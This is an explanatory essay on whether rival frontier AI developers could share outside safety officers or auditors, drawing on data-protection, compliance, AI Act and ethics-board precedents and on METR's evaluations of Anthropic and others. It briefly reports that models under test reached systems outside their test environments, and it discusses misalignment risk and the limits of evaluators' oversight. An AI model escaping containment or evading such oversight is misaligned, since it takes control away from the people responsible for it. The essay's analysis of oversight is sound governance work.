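# Shared external safety officers for competing AI developers

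## What a shared safety officer is and why the question has arisen

A shared safety officer is an outside person or organisation that oversees safety at two or more competing frontier AI developers at the same time. Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The question is whether an officer who reviews one company's new model may also review a rival's, and whether this would make either model safer.

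Other industries already have versions of this arrangement. EU law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on privacy compliance and monitors it. The officer may be an outsider with several clients. Some financial firms hire an outside chief compliance officer to run their compliance programmes, and large accounting firms routinely audit companies that compete with each other. In AI, the practice has started before the rules for it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

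### Officers, auditors and evaluators

"Overseer" can mean any outsider who checks a company's safety work, which covers several different jobs. A safety officer is a named person with continuing duties in a company's safety decisions. An auditor examines a company against a standard and gives an opinion. An evaluator tests AI models or company practices and reports findings, with or without a fixed standard. To tell them apart, it helps to ask how long their duties last, whether they can make decisions, and to whom they owe loyalty.

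| Role | Duties | Power | Loyalty | Nearest example at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer | Continuing | Takes part in decisions | The company | Responsible Scaling Officer (an employee) |
| Auditor | One engagement, often repeated | Gives an opinion | Mixed: the company pays, outsiders rely on the opinion | Yearly third-party compliance review |
| Evaluator | One engagement or a longer stay | Reports findings | Mainly the public, within confidentiality terms | External reviewers of Risk Reports |

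The examples come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The yearly reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore find that the company complied fully without judging whether its models are dangerous.

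The external reviewers have a broader role. They receive a nearly complete copy of the Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic account of the dangers its models pose and what it does about them. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning, the level of risk and its redactions (the material it removed before publication). They can publicly disagree with Anthropic, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic commits to such a review in two cases. The first is when the report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that an outside reader could not judge its conclusions. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps govern the company, requests a review, though that review may cover only part of the report and may stay private.

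Some proposals fall between the roles. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to verify a slowdown in AI development. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have a right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They would have an officer's continuing presence but none of the authority. If rival companies shared such a person, the continuing presence would probably matter more than the job title. Someone who works inside two rivals knows what each is about to do, whereas someone who visits them six months apart knows only what each was doing at the time of the visit.

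A company "outsources" a post when it buys the work from an outside firm or contractor instead of employing someone. A "fractional" officer works part-time for several clients. An outsourced officer may have only one client, and a fractional officer's clients may be unrelated. The difficulties particular to a shared safety officer arise because the clients compete with one another.

### The post inside the company

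Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer gives the clearest picture of the job that an outsider would take over or assist. The policy defines the officer as a designated member of staff who is responsible for carrying it out, with six listed duties:

- proposing updates to the policy;
- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments;
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
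- overseeing how the company carries the policy out, including whether the work gets enough resources;
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches;
- making judgement calls on what the policy means.

The officer and the chief executive also give final approval to each Risk Report and decide together whether the risk assessment is good enough to support the company's plans. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

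Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Both held another senior job at the same time, so a part-time officer would not be new. An outsider, however, would have different loyalties. Anthropic requires its external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, which a co-founder presumably has, but its governance rules contain no such requirement for the Responsible Scaling Officer.

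It seems one person could perform some of these duties for two rival developers. Interpreting the policy, or hearing an employee's complaint about a breach, takes judgement and some distance from management, and an outsider might well be better at it. Approving deployments is much harder to share, because a person with that power at two competitors would influence which of them releases first. Reviewing contracts would let the same person see both companies' major partnerships. It is easier to imagine an outsider who supports the internal officer by challenging the risk assessments and advising on them, while an employee keeps the power of approval. To go any further, Anthropic would have to amend its policy, which requires the officer to be a member of staff.

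### The White House Accord

The deadline at the end of December comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (president of OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI, now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia). In the months before, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments.

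As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out, the commitments form four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
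2. an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether the company fixes the problems that come to light;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

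The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the Accord creates no new legal requirements.

Only the third layer, the outside audit, bears on sharing. The outsider checks whether the company's controls work, but the Accord gives no outsider a say in whether a given model should be on the market. The outsider also reports to a committee of the company's own board, so by the loyalty test the role is closer to the company than to the public, whichever of the two titles the company picks.

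The September text contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have in place minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board review is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

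A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the September announcement came with no enforcement mechanism. "Morally binding" is Trump's own phrase. After the December meeting, the news site Semafor still described the accord as "nonbinding" but judged that the meeting "adds heft", in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan points out that there is also no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 30 December will have met its deadline, however long the audit takes.

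The order of the dates is also odd, because an auditor needs a standard to audit against and the companies have given themselves until a month after the hiring deadline to produce theirs. Those standards are internal, so there could be six of them. Krywko found in September that there was no accepted outside standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. Whoever starts work in January may well work as an evaluator rather than an auditor, regardless of the job title.

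Even the length of the auditor's job is unclear. According to the White House statement, the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model ...", which could mean that the auditor does the monitoring or that only the internal team does. Stan assigns it to the internal team in the list of deadlines and to the auditors in the headline. If the auditor also monitors, the companies have promised something closer to a standing overseer, which would raise most of the same difficulties as a shared officer if it had several clients.

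### Whether all six could hire the same auditor

Nothing in the Accord stops the six companies from choosing the same auditor. It does not specify who would carry out the outside evaluations, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and has a commercial interest in stricter rules for assessors, but the observation fits other accounts of the text. The Accord does use the word "independent", but this ordinarily means independent of the company under review, and an auditor with six competing clients could meet that standard as easily as an auditor with one. The lack of definitions would also let a company choose a firm that had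 helped to design the controls under review, which worries Desai more than sharing does. The six companies could even discuss a common choice at their regular meetings on standards, if competition law permits it.

A company's own rules may be stricter. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's choice of external reviewers, under a revision of 29 April (Anthropic, 2026). The conflict-of-interest rules in Anthropic's policy cover financial stakes in Anthropic and close personal ties to people there. They do not mention work for a rival, so a reviewer who also works at OpenAI would not break them.

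Another criterion in the same policy could still exclude a shared overseer. Anthropic wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, and it gives teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies" as an example of whom to avoid. An organisation that lived on fees from all six signatories could survive losing any one of them, but it would still fail this test because it would depend on the industry as a whole. Anthropic wrote the rule for reviewers of its Risk Reports and might not apply it to an auditor it hires under the Accord.

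Anthropic is open to common oversight in principle. In its recommendations for the industry, it argues that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, deciding which must make a case that their systems are safe and whether that case is adequate. It suggests that, until then, independent bodies such as auditors might do something similar by voluntary agreement. This would be a shared overseer with considerable authority, well beyond anything in the Accord.

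The arguments for and against sharing have yet to be tested. Supporters can argue that qualified auditors are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko of having audited around 30 AI companies, holds that an audit team must match the development team role for role. If that is right, there may not be enough qualified people for six separate teams. An overseer who sees several companies can also notice when one lacks a safeguard the others have, and has less to fear from offending any single client. But the overseer would know each company's secrets while working with its rivals, and a leak could wipe out a developer's lead. Overseers can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests or share the outlook of the people they oversee. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's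 staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Having more clients of the same kind might worsen or dilute that effect. Any blind spot in a shared overseer would also affect every company that relies on it.

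## What powers outsourced officers hold in other fields

How much a shared overseer's loyalties and blind spots matter depends on what the overseer can do when a client is wrong, and outsiders in other fields have very different powers. An external data protection officer (DPO) can advise the client against a mistake. An outsourced chief compliance officer (CCO) runs the programme that should prevent it. An authorised representative under the EU's AI Act has to resign and report it. A commercial ethics board can refuse to let a medical study begin.

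### External data protection officers

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets out the role of the data protection officer (DPO) in Articles 37 to 39. Public bodies must appoint a DPO, and so must organisations whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data, such as health records. The DPO can be an employee or an outsider on a service contract, and the tasks are the same either way. The DPO advises the organisation and its staff on privacy law, monitors whether they comply with it, advises on impact assessments (written analyses of how a risky project could affect people's privacy) and acts as the regulator's contact.

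None of this includes a power to stop anything. The company makes the decisions and answers for them, and the DPO is not personally liable if the company breaks the law. In place of authority, the officer gets some protection when giving unwelcome advice. Under Article 38, the company:

- may not instruct the officer on how to carry out the tasks;
- may not dismiss or penalise the officer for carrying them out;
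- must let the officer report directly to the highest level of management;
- must provide the resources and access that the work requires;
- must make sure that the officer's other duties do not create a conflict of interests.

The officer, in turn, owes the company secrecy.

European privacy regulators explained these rules in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016). A company may not tell its DPO what result to reach, how to investigate a complaint, whether to consult the regulator or how to interpret the law. The ban on penalties also covers indirect penalties, such as a delayed promotion, and mere threats.

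If a DPO thinks a project is risky enough to need an impact assessment and the company disagrees, the company can overrule the officer at its own legal risk, but it cannot dismiss the officer for giving the advice. The guidelines recommend that the company record its reasons and let the DPO present a dissenting opinion to top management and the decision-makers. The DPO can also go to the regulator, because the duty of secrecy does not rule out asking it for advice. This is probably the officer's most useful power, since the regulator can investigate the company and order changes, and the officer does not need the company's permission to contact it.

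A team at an outside firm can also do the job. Every member must be free of conflicts of interest and has the same protection against dismissal, and the guidelines recommend naming one person as the lead for each client. For part-time officers, the regulators suggest fixing a percentage of working time for the role and drawing up a work plan, so that other work doesn't crowd it out.

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered how far data protection officers (DPOs) are protected against dismissal, in a case that happened to involve a shared officer. An employee of the German company X-FAB Dresden had served since 2015 as DPO for X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries, each of which had appointed him separately. He also chaired X-FAB's works council, the body that represents its employees. In December 2017 the companies dismissed him as DPO at the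 request of the state data protection authority. German law allowed such a dismissal only for just cause, and X-FAB argued in court that the two posts were incompatible.

In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU accepted that national law may protect DPOs more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as a company can still dismiss an officer who lacks the necessary skills or independence. The court also held that a conflict of interests may exist where the officer's other duties involve determining "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", since the officer is supposed to review those choices independently. It left the German courts to decide whether chairing a works council involved such duties. The most important passage for outside officers repeats an earlier ruling that the GDPR's ban on dismissal covers people on service contracts as well as employees.

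An outside officer may find that ban hard to rely on in practice. DataGuard, which supplies external DPOs, assures potential customers in *External data protection officers* that it is much easier to stop working with an outsider than with an employee. The client only has to end the contract on time or let it expire. Cancelling in retaliation for unwelcome advice is still illegal, but a client that lets a one-year contract lapse usually doesn't have to give a reason, and the officer would struggle to prove what it was.

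European regulators seem to be aware of the problem. After a joint survey of DPOs, the EDPB (2024), the board of privacy regulators that replaced the working party, recommended that national authorities support efforts to protect officers' independence "regardless of the form of the contract". The survey also revealed a lack of resources.

### Whether a DPO may serve rivals

Regulators have punished companies for appointing DPOs with conflicts of interest, but the well-known cases don't involve rival clients. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined a company whose DPO was also its head of compliance. GDPR Summary's *DPO conflict of interest* says the regulator found the conflict while investigating a data breach. It chose a fine over an order to appoint someone else because it considered the company seriously negligent, even though the conflict was unintentional. In 2022 the Berlin regulator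 fined a company whose DPO was also managing director of two service firms that processed personal data for it. *Data Protection Officers wearing multiples hats*, by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, lists a German conflict of this kind and an Italian one in which a company asked its DPO to represent it in court. In all three cases, the DPO's other role also served the company.

The GDPR does not bar a DPO from serving competitors. Article 37 expressly lets a corporate group share one officer, provided that each site can easily reach that person, and it lets several public bodies do the same. Guidance from the EDPS (2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, covers a similar option for those institutions. The Polish regulator, UODO, considers unrelated companies in *Can different enterprises not forming part of the same group designate a single DPO?* It concludes that the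 GDPR does not prohibit them from appointing the same person, on the "absolute condition" that the officer can genuinely do the job for each of them. It addresses the officer's time and attention but does not discuss what happens if the clients compete.

A regulator could still object to a DPO serving a particular pair of clients, because the CJEU's open-ended test bars a DPO from taking on duties that "could impair the execution of the functions" of the role. For the most part, however, the GDPR relies on the duty of secrecy to deal with rivalry between clients. That may be enough for privacy work, where an officer will seldom learn anything that decides which of two clients wins a market, but it is less clearly enough for an officer who knows when two AI developers plan to release their next models.

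The conflict rule would be awkward to apply at an AI company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves deployments and oversees compliance with the safety policy, and usually holds another senior job. The working party's guidelines treat chief executives, chief operating officers and heads of IT as likely to have a conflict. A chief science officer at an AI developer seems a clearer case than any of those. Hiring an outsider would remove the conflict only if someone else approved deployments, because otherwise the outsider would also be monitoring their own decisions.

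### Outsourced compliance officers

An outsourced chief compliance officer (CCO) is more closely involved in the client's daily work. Rules introduced by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2003 require investment advisers and funds to adopt written compliance policies, appoint a CCO to administer them and review them at least once a year. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the SEC's position at the time was that a CCO should have the authority to develop and enforce the policies. An outsider in this post can therefore write the client's manual, train its staff and inspect its records. The client remains legally responsible for the results.

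Investment advisers commonly share chief compliance officers (CCOs). Financial Planning's *More RIAs are outsourcing their compliance. Is that a problem?* reports that a third party paid nearly 8% of the CCOs at SEC-registered advisers in 2024, and that more than 2,500 CCOs are responsible for two or more advisers. Most outsourced CCOs have only two or three clients, but no regulation sets a limit. One CCO told the magazine about serving 14 firms and described six to eight as a good number. With so many advisers sharing CCOs, some clients of the same CCO must compete with each other.

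In 2015 SEC examiners studied nearly 20 firms that outsourced the role of chief compliance officer (CCO). They interviewed CCOs and senior employees and asked, among other things, whether the CCO had enough authority and resources and whether the compliance programme was designed to prevent violations. They published the results as a risk alert, a notice to firms about weaknesses examiners have found.

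Time spent with the client made much of the difference. CCOs who often met employees in person understood the business better, and examiners found fewer mismatches between the firm's written policies and its practices. Other CCOs rarely visited the office and reviewed only a few documents when they did. Mondaq's *SEC Concern Over Outsourcing Compliance Functions* (2015) reports that examiners thought these CCOs also had less authority inside the firm. They presumably had the same formal powers as other CCOs, but employees who hardly ever saw them had little reason to change how they worked.

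Access to records also mattered. Some CCOs could obtain any records they thought necessary for the yearly review, while others relied on the firm to choose the records. According to the alert, reviews by the first group "more accurately reflected the registrants' actual practices" (registrants are the firms under SEC supervision). A firm that chooses the records can leave out the ones it wants to hide, so a right to inspect is much less useful if the client controls what the officer sees. The law firm Venable (2016) considered the examiners' criticism of the yearly reviews the harshest in the alert.

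The examiners also found CCOs using generic checklists and template manuals, some of which missed risks in the client's business and included rules for activities the client did not carry out. Some CCOs did not know the firm well enough to notice when it answered a questionnaire incorrectly. An outsider with many clients has a reason to reuse material, because much of the saving comes from reuse. Two AI developers that train and test their models differently could easily get the same questionnaire from the same overseer, and both could pass it. Morgan Lewis adds that the examiners worried about CCOs with too few resources for all their clients, particularly where the clients had very different businesses and were far apart.

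The examiners' findings are useful evidence about how outsourcing goes wrong, but they cannot show that outsourcing causes the problems. The sample was small, and the examiners did not compare these firms with similar ones that employed their own chief compliance officer. An in-house officer can also rely on a template or accept whatever files management provides.

Seven years later, the SEC tried to regulate the practice. Its *Outsourcing by Investment Advisers* (2022) would have prohibited advisers from outsourcing certain important functions unless they investigated the provider beforehand and monitored it afterwards. The legal site LexBlog counted outsourced CCOs among the functions covered. As an example of the harm, the SEC cited Aegis Capital, where failures by an outsourced CCO and the firm's chief operating officer led to official filings that grossly overstated its assets and number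 of clients.

The proposal also dealt with what happens when many firms depend on one provider. The SEC described a corrupted software update at a widely used fund accounting company, which left an estimated 66 advisers and 1,200 funds without system-generated valuations for several days. Faulty software spreads faster than bad advice, but people soon notice missing valuations. If one overseer applied a mistaken safety judgement to several AI developers, the mistake might go unnoticed for much longer.

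In June 2025 the SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) dropped the outsourcing proposal, along with others, and the agency said it did not intend to issue final rules. An adviser can still hire an outside CCO without meeting the proposed tests, and the main safeguard is that the adviser is held responsible if the arrangement fails.

### The AI Act's authorised representative

The EU's AI Act already gives outsiders a small role at AI developers. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The representative verifies that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation and met its other obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and cooperates with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The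 Act exempts some open-source models from this requirement, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk.

A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking its obligations under the Act must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office that it has done so and why. A DPO, by contrast, may choose whether to consult the regulator about a client's conduct. Having no choice makes the representative's duty easier to carry out in one respect, because the representative can tell an angry client that the law required it.

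Taken literally, the duty is also rather crude because it has no threshold for seriousness. A missing document could require the representative to resign, just as a concealed danger could, though a sensible representative would presumably ask the developer to fix the document first. Article 54 gives the representative no right to test the model, so the representative will mostly know what the developer has chosen to send. The article does not require the representative to be independent of the developer, which could appoint its own European subsidiary. It also does not prevent two rivals from appointing the same outside firm.

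Another gap is that the article requires the AI Office to be informed only when the representative ends the mandate, not when the developer does. A developer that saw a resignation coming could try to replace the representative first. It would still legally need a successor, but the successor might not learn what the dispute had been about.

### Commercial ethics boards

Ethics boards have the strongest of these powers. In the United States, researchers who want to test a new drug or medical device on people generally need approval from an institutional review board, which can approve the study, demand changes or turn it down. Many universities and hospitals have their own boards. Commercial boards sell the same service to clients, including drug and device makers that compete with one another.

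In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether the system worked. Its investigators set up fictitious companies, forged documents and invented a medical device, then sent three real boards a plan for testing the device on people. Kutz (2009) presented the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

Two of the boards rejected the plan. ProPublica reports that reviewers called it "a piece of junk", and that one had seen nothing riskier while serving on the board. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, thought the same study "probably pretty safe" and approved it unanimously. Coast later admitted its mistake and promised reforms. The investigators also invented a board and named it in an application that the federal health department accepted.

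Three boards are too few to estimate how often real ones make such mistakes, and two of the three did what they should. But a company needs only one approval, and it can take a rejected study to another board. Suppose that each board independently has a one in three chance of passing a bad study. A company that can try three boards then gets the study through with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, compared with 33% if it had to accept a single board's decision. This is only an illustration, but it shows how letting a company choose its overseers can weaken their power to refuse, even when most of them are competent.

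If all frontier developers had to use one overseer, none of them could look for a more lenient one, which is a point in favour of sharing. But a lenient shared overseer would be lenient with every developer, and there would be no second board to object to a bad plan.

Federal officials had little capacity to catch bad boards. The law required the department to consider whether the boards named in applications were adequate, but PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing* reports that the director of the responsible office told the GAO this would take more staff. When the GAO returned to the subject in 2023, it found that federal agencies inspected relatively few boards and, even after decades of mandatory review, had not worked out how to measure whether the boards protected people effectively. By then commercial boards were reviewing a growing share of drug research.

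### What would carry over to training and releasing a model

A company plans a large training run or a major release well in advance, so an outsider has time to advise on it or even approve it. Other decisions come up without warning. If a model under test turns out to have reached a system outside its test environment, somebody may have to decide within hours whether to shut it down. An ethics board that has to gather its members for a vote would be too slow to help, as would a compliance officer who visits once a quarter. The overseer could instead agree with the company beforehand on the conditions under which staff must stop, and check afterwards that they did. To do more than this, the overseer would need someone on site or on call at each client who knows the current work well enough to help at short notice.

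The DPO's powers would be the easiest to copy. A developer could promise by contract to give its overseer no instructions on what to conclude, to involve the overseer early, to write down its reasons whenever it rejects the overseer's advice, and to let the overseer put a dissent to the board. None of this would require a new law or delay a release by more than a few days. These steps would also leave a record of who knew about a danger and went ahead anyway, which might make executives more careful. Under the White House Accord, though, the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. To match a DPO, the auditor would also need permission to take a concern to a public authority without asking the company, and the authority would need the power to act on it.

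It is harder to imagine a shared outsider running a developer's safety programme the way a chief compliance officer (CCO) runs a compliance programme. The SEC's examiners found that outsourced CCOs did well when they were often present and could get any record they wanted. An overseer who met that standard at two frontier developers would know nearly everything about both. Without that presence and access, the overseer could give them only a generic programme.

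All of these arrangements are vulnerable to cancellation, since a voluntary contract lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. A longer contract that the company could end only for a stated cause would help, but a developer that thought it was losing a race might still break the contract and pay the damages. Article 54 suggests a partial answer, which is to require the overseer, by contract, to tell a regulator or the public why the relationship ended, whichever side ended it. That would close the gap in the AI Act and make it harder to dismiss an overseer quietly. An overseer could also act on this within hours by resigning. But a resignation does not stop a training run, and an overseer can use it only once per client. Even the financial cushion of having several clients would disappear if the others became alarmed and left as well.

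The power to refuse would be the most valuable power over decisions to train or release a model, and it is the hardest to secure through a voluntary contract. A drug company cannot dismiss its ethics board and start the trial, because the law requires some board's approval. An AI developer that had only promised to seek approval could dismiss the overseer and release the model anyway, or hire another overseer who would approve it. Legislators could prevent release without approval by making approval a legal requirement. Preventing developers from replacing an overseer who refuses would need a further rule, perhaps that a developer must show each new overseer any earlier refusal and the reasons for it.

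## What outside evaluators can see and do inside rival AI companies

No outside evaluator can yet block a frontier AI developer from training or releasing a model. METR and the few organisations doing similar work depend on what a company lets them see and publish. Contracts set those limits, and the contracts changed a good deal during 2026.

### One exercise at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing so far to a shared safety officer at work. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise and is about misalignment, the risk that the AI agents these companies use internally pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR assessed all four companies from 16 February to 16 March and published the report in May.

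The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) first advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements. Each company then gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which customers often see only in summary). The companies also answered a questionnaire and supplied unpublished information, such as how they used the models themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this access as unprecedented.

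After testing the models and analysing the answers, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR would publish, according to METR's summary, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR told readers that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers have to take this on trust, but without it they could not tell whether a conclusion had thin evidence or a company had removed the best evidence for it.

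A voluntary exercise also needs a rule for companies that drop out. If a company can withdraw before publication without METR naming it, readers cannot tell it from a company that never joined. Promising this anonymity makes joining less risky, and cautious companies may insist on it. But the company with the worst results has the strongest reason to withdraw, and a report on only the remaining companies would make the industry look safer than it is.

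Asking rivals the same questions in the same month makes a weak answer from one company stand out beside three better ones. The answers go out of date quickly, though. In June, OpenAI updated its answers to the questionnaire for METR's (2026) evaluation of a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave METR the finished model and a "railfree" version of it. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results, which effectively gave OpenAI a veto over publication.

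### Reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show how much an evaluator can do without any power over the company's decisions. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's discussion of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable model. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary of the results counted one missing response as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

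Anthropic planned changes to the report, so METR wrote a second review to cover them. It published both versions, explained the differences and recommended that readers use the original. The review led Anthropic to rework its safety argument and left a public record of the argument's flaws, but it came too late to affect the model's release.

Such a review can take a lot of work on both sides. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), by the Japanese news editor 春夏冬, describes a pilot in which SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the same February report's section on chemical and biological risks. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review.

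Anthropic had the same rights over a METR review that appeared in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions before publication. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do and less to the company's safeguards and training. They also urged Anthropic to publish four pieces of information that it had withheld from the public version of its report.

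A veto that a company never uses may still make a reviewer more cautious, and outsiders could not tell. These reviews are critical enough to suggest that the effect was small. It might be larger if a reviewer had something alarming to report, which is when a veto would matter most.

### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that each frontier company commit to "giving ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not its rivals followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do likewise.

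A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR had started work on these terms. Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports, and access to internal tools and systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 lists what Anthropic withholds: customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege and details of the models' architecture. On everything else, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

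Anthropic withholds architecture from evaluators because they also work with other companies and might leak it accidentally. It considers architecture especially damaging to leak and usually of little use in assessing risk. Where architecture does matter, Anthropic says it will share it after explicit internal approval. This seems a sensible compromise for now, although it lets Anthropic decide what is relevant to evaluating its own risks.

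METR's team belongs to the highest of three classes of evaluator, which 春夏冬 sets out as follows:

| Class | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic decides is necessary for a narrow investigation | Findings that Anthropic has approved |
| 2 | More than in class 1 | Findings without approval; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and the evaluator can say publicly whether they were justified |
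| 3 (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees, including training and safeguards in operation | The same as in class 2 |

Anthropic's other partners are at an earlier stage, with less access and weaker rights to publish. They include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, whose work Anthropic itself pays for. Anthropic would eventually like several class 3 evaluators, each publishing its own analysis of the company's major decisions.

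Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't silence the evaluators. This is true of their conclusions, but Anthropic can still require METR to remove evidence that falls into set categories, such as a passage that would reproduce confidential intellectual property. Anthropic also has the final say on what belongs in a category. METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified and how much access it really had, but readers still won't know what was removed.

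It is also unclear how soon the narrower rules took effect. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". That right is far broader than a few set categories, and Anthropic used it to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR and Anthropic may have agreed these terms before the October announcement. If they did not, the categories are less narrow in practice than they sound.

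METR had the private version of Anthropic's August report and a large amount of other unpublished data, and it could still publish a disagreement with the company on the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

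### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. A bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, so supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks to spot dangerous risk-taking before it threatens the public. METR's team has a similar advantage over an outside evaluator who tests only the finished model, because the team can see how Anthropic trains a model and whether the safeguards work.

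The comparison is weaker on authority. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't ask them to leave. Gyges argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take back, and that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a meaningful check on it. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic had published its terms. METR now has the right to publish embarrassing findings without Anthropic's approval, which addresses part of the complaint. But Anthropic granted that right voluntarily, so the objection about revocation still stands.

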